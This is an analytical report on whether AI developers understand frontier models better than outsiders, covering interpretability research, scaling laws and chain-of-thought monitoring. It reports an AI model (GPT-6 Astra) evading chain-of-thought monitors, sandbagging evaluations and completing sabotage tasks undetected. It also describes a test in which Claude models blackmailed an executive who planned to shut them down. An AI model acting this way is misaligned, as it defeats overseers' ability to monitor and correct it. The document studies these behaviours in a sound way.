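# Does the opacity of deep learning narrow the gap between AI insiders and outsiders?

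## Insiders, outsiders and the meaning of opacity

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train such models, and the people who do the training also supply much of what the public hears about what the next model will be able to do, which dangers are serious, and whether a particular release is safe. Legislators and ordinary users can seldom check these judgements themselves, so they have to decide how far to defer, which means accepting a judgement because of who makes it.

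The usual reason to defer to a technology's makers is that they understand what they make. A structural engineer knows what load each beam of her bridge carries, because she chose the beam for that load. Developers of frontier models do not claim to understand the inside of their systems in this way. Such admissions are not new. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes the line "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work" from a 2017 magazine article. When makers say they lack this understanding, it is unclear how much of the reason to defer to them remains.

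Even if AI developers do not fully understand their systems, they may still know more about them than outsiders do. Climate science gives one reason to think so. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) quote Eric Winsberg's observation that climate models are to some degree opaque to the people who build them as well as those who use them, since modellers do not always know which features account for a model's successes and failures. It would be odd to infer that a climate modeller knows no more about her model than a passer-by does. Whether that inference is more reasonable for AI depends on what exactly the developers fail to understand, and on who else fails to understand it.

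### How developers train a model

A large language model, the kind of frontier model that answers in text, is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in layers. The text is first converted into numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers that the layers multiply by are the model's weights, and a frontier model has many billions of them.

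Programmers write the code that fixes how many layers there are and how they connect, and they start the weights at random values, so that the untrained network produces gibberish. They then run a passage of text through it and let it predict the next fragment. The code compares the prediction with the fragment that really follows and computes an error, *L*. For every weight *w*, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce that error, and the code moves the weight a little way in that direction:

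$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *η* is a small step size that the programmers choose. The code repeats this update over an enormous body of text. The company later adjusts the weights again in much the same way, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, or rewards for completing tasks.

People choose the data, the target and the rule for changing the weights, but they don't choose the individual weights. The code contains no rule for translating French or declining a dangerous request. Any such ability is in the weights, which are set by training.

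Someone who wrote the training code and can read every weight may still be unable to say why the model gave a certain answer. In one sense she has the complete explanation, because she can run the model again on the same input, print every intermediate number and, in principle, follow the arithmetic from beginning to end. But she lacks a way to turn the numbers into reasons. A single weight may affect answers on many unrelated subjects, and each answer also depends on a vast number of other weights, so no single weight stands for a fact or a rule.

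The philosopher Paul Humphreys met the same difficulty in computer simulation, well before the current models. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could pick out turbulence or temperature by reading it. Physicists can talk about water because they already have those higher-level concepts from elsewhere. Researchers have few such concepts for the inside of a neural network. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, is largely a search for them.

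The claim that nobody knows how a model works can mean two things. Doboszewski and Elder, following Anders Søgaard, distinguish not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input from not knowing why training gave the weights their values. Anyone who has the weights can investigate the first. Investigating the second also requires the training data and the history of the training run, which the company usually keeps private. So developers have an advantage over outsiders even in understanding how a model works, where the two are supposed to be equally ignorant.

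### Opaque to whom

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not then know all of the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to go through.

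Because the definition refers to a time, opacity can end, for instance when someone invents a better method of analysis. The definition also refers to a person, so calling a model opaque is incomplete without specifying to whom. The word "all" sets a very high standard, since one missing element is enough to make a process opaque. A model can therefore be opaque both to someone who knows nearly everything relevant and to someone who knows almost nothing. Partial opacity matters most for comparing insiders and outsiders, but Humphreys only remarks in a footnote that readers could construct definitions of partial and full opacity for themselves.

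This report compares three groups. Insiders train or test frontier models at the companies that develop them. Informed outsiders, such as academics and independent evaluators, have technical knowledge of AI but no part in training the model in question. Lay outsiders, including most legislators, must judge the risk without technical training in AI.

Different things keep each of these groups from understanding a model. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which discusses spam filters, credit scoring and similar classification systems, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical training, and the way machine learning itself works at the scale that makes it useful. They apply to the three groups as follows.

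| Source of opacity | Insider | Informed outsider | Lay outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Mostly absent | Present | Present |
| Lack of technical training | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Nature of machine learning | Present | Present | Present |

("Mostly", because a company may also keep information from some of its own staff.)

Only the opacity that comes from the nature of machine learning affects everyone. Doboszewski and Elder draw a similar line between opacity due to the complexity of a computation, which affects all users equally, and opacity due to restricted access or a particular user's position. Their example of the second kind is COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand, so a defendant's expert with access to it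 could presumably follow it. However, giving an expert access to a frontier model would not make the model intelligible.

When developers call their own models opaque, they are describing the bottom row of the table. That kind of opacity affects all three groups, so it doesn't show which group knows more. The differences are in the other rows, and they depend on which two groups are compared. Informed outsiders know less than insiders mainly because of secrecy, but also because insiders learn by doing the work. Lay outsiders know less than informed outsiders because they lack technical training, and compared with insiders they face both secrecy and a lack of training. Burrell separated these kinds of opacity because they need different remedies. If a company published its test records, for example, that would help the academic a good deal but would hardly help the legislator unless somebody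 explained them to him.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who knows, or could know, how a system reached its output. In *shallow* opacity, the person affected does not know, but the institution that runs the system knows or could find out. A typical example is a bank that rejects a credit card application without giving reasons, which Müller regards as a matter of power more than of technology. In *standard* opacity, the experts do not know either, because the system learned its patterns from data. In *deep* opacity, the experts could not know even with their best efforts.

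Shallow opacity corresponds roughly to secrecy, and standard opacity to Burrell's point about machine learning. Müller's argument for deep opacity concerns privacy, although the term sounds like a natural description of a frontier model. Analysts can establish what a given method reveals about the people in a dataset, but not what a future method will reveal, or what will come out when somebody combines the dataset with another one. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in databases whose owners thought them anonymous. Showing that a network's weights are beyond understanding would take a separate argument.

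Müller also wavers on whether experts can overcome standard opacity. He writes that it is partly about what experts can know even after research, but when he introduces deep opacity, he contrasts it with cases that an expert analyst can overcome. If research can reduce standard opacity, at least in part, it will tend to do so first for whoever has the model, the computers and the staff to do the research, even if everyone faces the same obstacle today.

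### Four things an insider might know better

"Knowing more about the model" runs together several kinds of knowledge, and opacity threatens them unequally.

Knowledge of the mechanism means knowing how the computations inside the model lead to its answers. Developers say they lack this knowledge. An insider may have better tools for studying the computations, but an informed outsider with a copy of the weights can study them too.

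People who train models also learn which mixtures of data help, what a failing run looks like in its early hours, and which fixes tend to cause trouble elsewhere. Much of this is practical knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and may be unable to state as theory. They can write some of it down, as with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, data or computing power. Humphreys's definition allows a person to have such knowledge of a process that is opaque to her, just as cooks knew a great deal about cooking before anyone understood its chemistry.

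The company's private record consists of the results of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), the behaviour of earlier versions, and the failures that the company noticed and corrected before release. Insiders know these things because they are allowed to read the files. An informed outsider with the same files could learn most of them within a week, so this advantage comes almost entirely from access, meaning what a person may inspect or run, rather than from skill.

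Legislators and the public mostly want to know what the model will do next. Fully understanding the mechanism would help greatly with that, but there are other ways to find out. Doboszewski and Elder argue that people can establish the reliability of an opaque method without understanding its inner workings, by embedding it in a wider practice of checking and tracking how often it is right. Scientists trusted microscopes on such grounds. Doboszewski and Elder's own example is machine learning that reconstructs images of black holes from sparse radio data, which they say astronomers should trust only where other methods provide independent checks on the results.

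That argument partly restores the insiders' claim to judge behaviour, since predicting behaviour doesn't require a theory of the mechanism. It is weaker for a frontier model than for a telescope. An imaging algorithm does one job under conditions that astronomers can describe in advance, whereas a general-purpose model receives requests that nobody tried during testing, and for many of them there is no independent method to check the answer against. The argument also supports outsiders, because anyone can begin to compile a track record once a model is on sale, though before release only the company and whomever it lets in can do so.

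### Relying on someone else's reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a layperson B who cannot check an expert A's claim but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing it. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, not evidence for the claim itself, and the chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who does have evidence for the claim. B can check on A by asking another expert, C, but this only makes the chain longer. A senator who asks a professor about a company's safety claim is making this kind of check, and if secrecy keeps the company's evidence from the professor, it weakens the senator's check as well.

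Hardwig concludes that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to those they acknowledge as experts. But he holds that experts have an advantage only if sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question at hand. Developers have certainly inquired at length, though it is doubtful whether their kind of inquiry is effective for settling how a new model will behave, and the answer may well differ from one claim to the next.

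The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who do the work. Formal qualifications have little to do with either. Their best-known example, from a study by Brian Wynne, is the sheep farmers of Cumbria after the Chernobyl fallout. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew things about hill sheep and rainwater on the fells that the government's scientists needed and were reluctant to hear. The line between the two kinds of expertise is not sharp, and Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, concede that peer reviewers are mainly interactional experts and yet clearly contribute.

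Insiders have contributory expertise in training frontier models. Many informed outsiders have at most interactional expertise, though an independent evaluator may be a contributory expert in testing. This need not put outsiders far behind. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, hold that a person can understand a practice through immersion in its practitioners' talk, without taking part, and that this understanding can equal theirs for technical judgements, though it does not enable anyone to do the work. They call the strongest form of the idea a bold conjecture and allow that it may be wrong. They also suggest that the understanding would decay or become distorted without continued contact with people who do the work. An academic who studies frontier models would find that contact hard to get, because the conversations she would need to join take place largely inside the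 companies.

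## The view that developers hardly understand their models better than outsiders

On one view of frontier AI, academics who cannot join the companies' conversations miss little that would help them understand the models. If nobody knows why the models do what they do, developers have no explanation to withhold from outsiders. Much of the evidence for this view comes from the developers themselves.

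### What developers admit

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay urging the field to put more effort into interpretability. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work", he wrote, adding that this tends to startle people who don't work on AI and that their worry is justified. He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake on a task it usually gets right.

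Amodei also argues that opacity limits prediction. Researchers worry about misaligned systems, which take harmful actions that their makers did not intend. Because developers cannot follow the mechanisms, he writes, they "cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors" and struggle to rule them out. He means rare and possibly concealed misbehaviour, and does not suggest that Anthropic cannot predict whether its next model will write decent French. He has an interest in the matter, since he writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. But he also concedes that opacity keeps models out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, an admission that could discourage customers.

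Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, list similar acknowledgements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and quote Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on interpretability, as saying "it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work." They also report that in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it. A partner at the firm who had made the same claim to US senators conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

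The admissions have continued as the models have improved, though not all of them concern how the models work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Altman writing in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences" of extremely capable AI. That remark is about AI's effects on the world, which can be hard to foresee even for people who understand the technology. Engineers in 1910, for example, understood the petrol engine but had little idea what cars would do to cities. A remark from the same week by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, bears more directly on whether developers understand their models. He wrote that auditing models for alignment, which means checking whether they stick to the goals their developers intended, "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

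### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that making a model gives its makers so little insight into it because models are "grown, not crafted". They contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue contained many numbers and generated many more as it ran. Its engineers could have said exactly what each one meant, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's play, because they had put every number there for a purpose. Nobody chose the weights of a language model for a purpose, so building the model does not give its developers this knowledge.

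Yudkowsky and Soares also say that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs, even though the neuroscientists cannot read every neuron and did not grow the researchers. If that is right, having a mature science of a thing helps people understand it more than having grown it and being able to read all of its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. These fractions are rhetorical, and they say they did not calculate a similar figure in the same piece.

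The success that most impressed Yudkowsky came from outside the large companies. Late in 2024, people were sharing a question that language models got wrong: which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11? Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had collected statistics on what kinds of text most strongly activated each place inside Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked the model the question, it chose 9.11. They looked up the places that were most active on the word "bigger", and the summaries mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those activations and the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He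 acknowledged that someone inside a company might have done something similar earlier without publishing it.

The metaphor of growing a model is ambiguous, however. Amodei, who also uses it and credits it to his co-founder Chris Olah, explains in a footnote that a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which dictate roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. A developer likewise sets the conditions of training. Amodei concludes that people understand such systems at the level of principles but not in detail. A developer with that kind of understanding cannot explain each detail of a model's behavior, but may well be able to predict its broad tendencies.

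### A case against deference that does not mention opacity

*Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, tells readers to stop deferring to AI insiders, though its argument doesn't rely on opacity. The essay responds to a sudden change of mind in the industry. Industry leaders had said for years that making models larger and training them on more data would keep improving them. Then news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and prominent insiders began to say that progress would come from other approaches. The essay takes this reversal as a sign that the earlier assurances had rested on guesswork.

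Narayanan and colleagues see little reason to give insiders' forecasts extra weight. Insiders have seen unreleased models, but many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their weights, so Narayanan and colleagues put the advantage at a few months at most, which is minor in a three-year forecast. They think people overestimate what companies know privately, above all about safety. Whistleblowers turned out to rely mostly on the same speculation as everyone else, although they did reveal new facts about OpenAI's safety processes. Narayanan and colleagues find just as much technical skill in academia, and doubt that such skill matters much for forecasts that amount to extending a trend line. The course of self-driving cars depended partly on whether societies would tolerate experiments on public roads, and engineers have no special insight into that.

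They give insiders less weight than other people because of commercial incentives. Ilya Sutskever had cause to talk up scaling while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money. He later founded a company with far less capital, and then had cause to say that the age of scaling was over. The essay offers this only as a possible explanation for his change of view, and it would be hard to prove, since new evidence might also have changed his mind.

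All of these reasons would apply even if developers fully understood their models. The argument from opacity would still hold if developers were several years ahead and had no shares to sell. The two arguments therefore support similar conclusions independently. They are also in some tension, because the claim that academia has as much AI expertise as industry assumes that such expertise exists, whereas the argument from opacity implies that both groups have little of the relevant kind. Opacity can at most bring insiders down to the level of informed outsiders, while a commercial motive could put them below it.

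The essay also differs in its target, which is forecasts of where the technology is going and what it will do to society. A reader could accept all of it and still believe a company's report of how often its current model refuses dangerous requests. The argument from opacity, by contrast, casts doubt on claims about a particular model, and its strength depends on how opaque the models still are.

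### What interpretability can explain in 2026

Amodei's essay describes the state of interpretability research in early 2025. Researchers had found that most single neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, and had learned to find combinations of neurons, called features, that correspond to clearer concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and suspected that even a small model might contain a billion. It had also traced a few short chains of features, such as the one from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Amodei said he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

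A paper that Anthropic published in July 2026 gives a good idea of how far the work has come. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word, whether or not it ever says it. At each position in a text the model carries a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer reads and changes. After the last layer a fixed table of weights converts the list into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. Applied to the earlier layers, the same table gives mostly nonsense, because the numbers there are not yet in their final form. To correct for this, the researchers measured what a small change at an earlier layer *ℓ* does to the final layer:

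$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The fraction is how much the final list at position *t′* changes for a small change in the list at layer *ℓ* and position *t*. 𝔼 is an average over positions and a thousand ordinary passages of text. A change may have effects peculiar to one passage, and averaging leaves the general tendency. Multiplying a list from layer *ℓ* by *J* and then applying the final table produces a ranking of words that a person can read. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of rates of change.

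The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens ranked it highly in the middle layers. Because that might have been a coincidence, they measured how much of the list of numbers lay in the "spider" direction and how much in the "ant" direction, and swapped the two amounts. When the computation continued with only this change, the model answered 6.

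The direction for "spider" could still have partly represented "8". To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly, at different depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, which indicates that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs. For this prompt, then, one can explain in ordinary words how the model gets from question to answer and support the explanation with experiments.

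The same experiments show how much remains unexplained. On fifty prompts with one unspoken step, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in a smaller model. The states that the lens can read account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, and some tasks bypass them altogether. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot predict which computations will pass through the readable states and cannot make sense of some readouts. They decline to claim that watching these states would be enough to catch a misaligned model, because bad behavior that training had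 reinforced often enough might bypass them, as continuing the Spanish passage does.

Interpretability is also the kind of understanding that insiders find hardest to keep to themselves. Anthropic released the code for its global workspace paper, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), by Nanda's team, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an Alibaba model with public weights. Nanda works for a rival laboratory but had no part in training Qwen, so he is an informed outsider to that model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), a survey of gaps in the field, likewise has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside others from universities and small nonprofits. The view that insiders and outsiders are nearly level looks about right for knowledge of mechanisms, provided that the outsiders have the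 weights, which they don't for a closed model like Claude.

### The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Developers have been able to follow a model's work more easily through its chain of thought than through its weights. The chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that most current frontier models write before they answer, and companies run automated monitors over it to look for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo (2026) recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following year.

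Astra bore out the warning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Published on 3 September, the *Safety overview* states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is less reassuring if the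 flags depend on the written reasoning, since the drop could then partly reflect that Astra is harder to monitor.

Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique for boosting Astra's performance may have made its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as a looped Transformer, a network that passes its numbers through the same layers repeatedly so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the method until nobody could follow the reasoning at all.

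Whatever the cause, the change narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought and kept the full text for itself. Where companies still do this, access to the full text gives insiders an advantage, which shrinks as the text reveals less.

### From "cannot explain" to "cannot predict"

None of these authors sets out the argument from opacity in full, but it runs roughly as follows.

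1. Developers cannot explain how the computations inside a frontier model produce its behaviour.
2. People who cannot explain how a system produces its behaviour cannot predict what it will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it.
3. So developers cannot predict what a new model will do in such situations.
4. Informed outsiders cannot predict it either.
5. One group deserves deference over another only on questions that it can answer better.
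6. So on what a new model will do in such situations, developers deserve no deference over informed outsiders.

Premise 1 is true of nearly everything a model does, although the spider example shows that developers can now explain a few simple answers. The argument goes wrong at premise 2, the step from explaining to predicting. In the comments on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter lists things that people predict or control well without a readable account of the mechanism, including the weather and a rocket's exhaust. Nobody can steer the exhaust once the engine is lit, but engineers can change the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. The commenter argues that developers are in a similar position because they can change what a model learns from. He also makes predictions that don't require looking at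 the weights, for example that every language model that is good at chess will turn out to have had plenty of chess in its training data.

So premise 2 is false as it stands. A weaker premise is more plausible, namely that people who don't know a system's mechanism can predict its behaviour only as far as new situations resemble those they have already observed. The weaker premise allows that developers can predict a good deal, but it still supports a version of the argument for the cases that worry Amodei, because a model that deceives its testers would behave differently when it mattered. He compares relying on the outward behaviour of such a model to finding out whether a man is a terrorist by asking him. Relatedly, he points out that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to give forbidden answers, and that at present the only way to find ones that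 work is by trial.

The Jacobian lens has shown how a test can mislead. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the July paper, describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never did, and its behaviour alone would have led anyone to predict that it never would. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" among the model's internal states before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those states and ran the scenario again, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Anthropic cautiously infers that the good behaviour may have depended in part on the model representing the situation as a test. The prediction from behaviour was too favourable,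 and the researchers needed some knowledge of the mechanism to discover this.

This example supports the weaker version of premise 2, but it counts against premise 4, that outsiders are no worse off. Anthropic could correct its prediction because it had the weights of Sonnet 4.5, and an academic who had only watched the model pass the test could not have done so. Premise 4 is also weak more generally, because two people who both lack an explanation may still differ greatly in how well they predict, as the climate modeller and the passer-by do. The argument from opacity shows that developers lack one basis for prediction, but not that they have no other, so it doesn't establish that they do no better than outsiders.

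### Plant breeders and drug makers

A second commenter under the LessWrong post says engineers can usually explain why bridges, planes and the Linux operating system behave as they do, but usually can't do so for other engineered things, such as plant varieties, most pharmaceutical drugs and trained AI models. The commenter finds it misleading to tell the public that "we have no idea" how AI works, since nobody would talk that way about a new kind of wheat.

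The comparison is a serious objection to premise 2. A breeder who crosses plants and keeps the best offspring over several seasons can predict fairly accurately how the variety will yield without knowing which genes are responsible. Doctors used ether for more than a century without a settled account of how it makes people unconscious. Regulators can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that it works and how often it does harm. Breeders and doctors have learned to predict from careful observation, and there seems to be no reason in principle why AI developers could not do the same.

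The usual reply is that AI lacks the conditions that make this possible for wheat and drugs. Patients in a drug trial resemble those who will take the drug later, the human body will be much the same in ten years, and every pill contains the same molecule. But users give a frontier model requests that its testers never imagined, and its developer replaces it before anyone has studied it for as long as a regulator studies a drug. The replacement may lack a property that people had come to rely on, as Astra lacked some of Sol's readability. Another commenter under the post observes that people have bred plants for millennia, long enough for experience to rule out many dangers. Yet another notes that an opaque drug can harm only the people who take it, while the harm from an AI system more capable than its makers might have no such limit.

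This reply is convincing about unusual situations and about harms that have not happened yet, but less convincing about everyday behaviour. Millions of people ask a popular model for much the same things every day, so its developer has a larger sample than any drug trial, and conditions are stable enough for the sample to be useful.

Even where the comparison holds, it doesn't always favour the maker. People trust a drug because of its trials, and a regulator who has the full trial data can judge the drug about as well as the company that invented it. An AI developer whose predictions came entirely from test results would likewise lose its advantage over outsiders once it handed the results over. The comparison with breeders is better for insiders, because someone who has walked the trial plots for twenty years can often pick out a promising seedling before it stands out in the yield tables,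 and may be unable to say how.

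## The view that training models gives practical knowledge

In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI companies should set the limits on AI themselves, because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). Futurism quotes him as adding that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". He wanted the leading companies to agree not to race to the bottom.

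Schmidt didn't explain how working in the industry gives people this understanding. "Industry" includes many executives and salespeople who have never trained a model, and it excludes academics who have. He also moved from who knows what AI can do to who should decide what it may do, and that decision depends on other people's interests as well as technical knowledge. He may have softened his position soon afterwards. In October, Harvard (2023) reported him as saying governments would need to lead on regulation, though they would find it hard to anticipate every misuse.

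A better case would rest on what people learn by training models. They change the data, the rewards or the settings, see what happens, and do this hundreds of times. They pick up regularities that no theory supplies, including some about how a model will behave. The philosopher Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, offers some support. Like Doboszewski and Elder, he thinks people can rely on an opaque algorithm if they have good indications that it is reliable, and he counts the competence of the experts who build and maintain it among those indications. So a developer's skill can be a reason to trust a model even if she cannot explain it, though how strong a reason depends on what she is skilled at.

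### Predicting the average error

The best-documented regularity concerns the error *L* that training reduces. Researchers found that its average over text that the model has not trained on falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power on training, and they describe the fall with a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_0 + a \cdot C^{-b}$$

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. *L*₀ is the irreducible error, which would remain however large the model became, because nobody could predict every next word of a text perfectly. The reducible error is *a·C*^(−*b*), where *a* sets its size and *b* sets how fast it shrinks as *C* grows. Researchers estimate *L*₀, *a* and *b* by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their errors.

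Suppose, as an invented example, that *b* is 0.05 and that a small model has an error of 2.5, of which 1.5 is irreducible. If the developer uses a thousand times as much computing power, the reducible part falls by about 29 percent, from 1.0 to 0.71, since 1,000^(−0.05) is about 0.71. The total error falls from 2.5 to 2.21. Halving the reducible part would take about a million times the original computing power. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and a company needs that predictability when deciding whether to pay for a very large run.

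An exponent of 0.05 is realistic. The influential *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported an exponent of about 0.054. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds values near 0.05 in nearly all studies that leave *L*₀ out of the formula. Including *L*₀ makes the fitted exponent larger, so the example probably understates how fast the reducible part shrinks.

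According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a skill, namely how often GPT-4 would write a correct short program on a test called HumanEval. It used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power and assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law as well:

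$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha \cdot C^{-k}$$

Here *α* and *k* are positive constants, again fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had predicted.

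OpenAI also acknowledged that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better. Even a developer with all the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still if she had extended the trend.

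An outsider can learn the formula from a published paper in an afternoon, but using it well takes more judgement. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted law can change with the range of computing power and the choice of training runs used to fit it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also warned that its predictions would break down at some point beyond the sizes it had tested, because two of its fitted equations eventually contradict each other. Small changes in the exponents move that point a long way.

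The formula also applies only to models whose training has gone well. OpenAI could not feasibly tune a run as large as GPT-4's by repeated trial, so it put much of the project's effort into finding methods that behaved the same way at every scale. It published the successful predictions but did not disclose the model's size, its data or the details of its training method. The predictions therefore came true partly because of know-how that readers could not get from OpenAI's report.

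### Keeping a training run going

In 2022, Meta gave outsiders an unusually close look at this kind of know-how when it released OPT-175B, a model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. It also published the logbook of the engineers who had kept the training going. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the logbook is 114 pages long and the training run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company released its notes so that other researchers could build on the work more easily.

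The run often went wrong. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the error sometimes diverged, meaning it shot up instead of continuing to fall. They could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and continuing with a lower learning rate, the step size *η* in the training rule. They noticed that when the error diverged, the scaling factor that the software used to keep tiny numbers from being rounded to zero tended to collapse to zero, and the last layer's outputs tended to grow suddenly. So they chose to restart from checkpoints at which the scaling factor still looked healthy and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink.

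Zhang and colleagues describe this only as a correlation, and they acted on it without a theory of why the signs went together. They also tried a simpler training rule, but the model stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor cured some divergences but not others. Google's engineers had similar trouble with PaLM, a large model of the same period. Its error spiked on about twenty occasions, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), and they recovered by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data.

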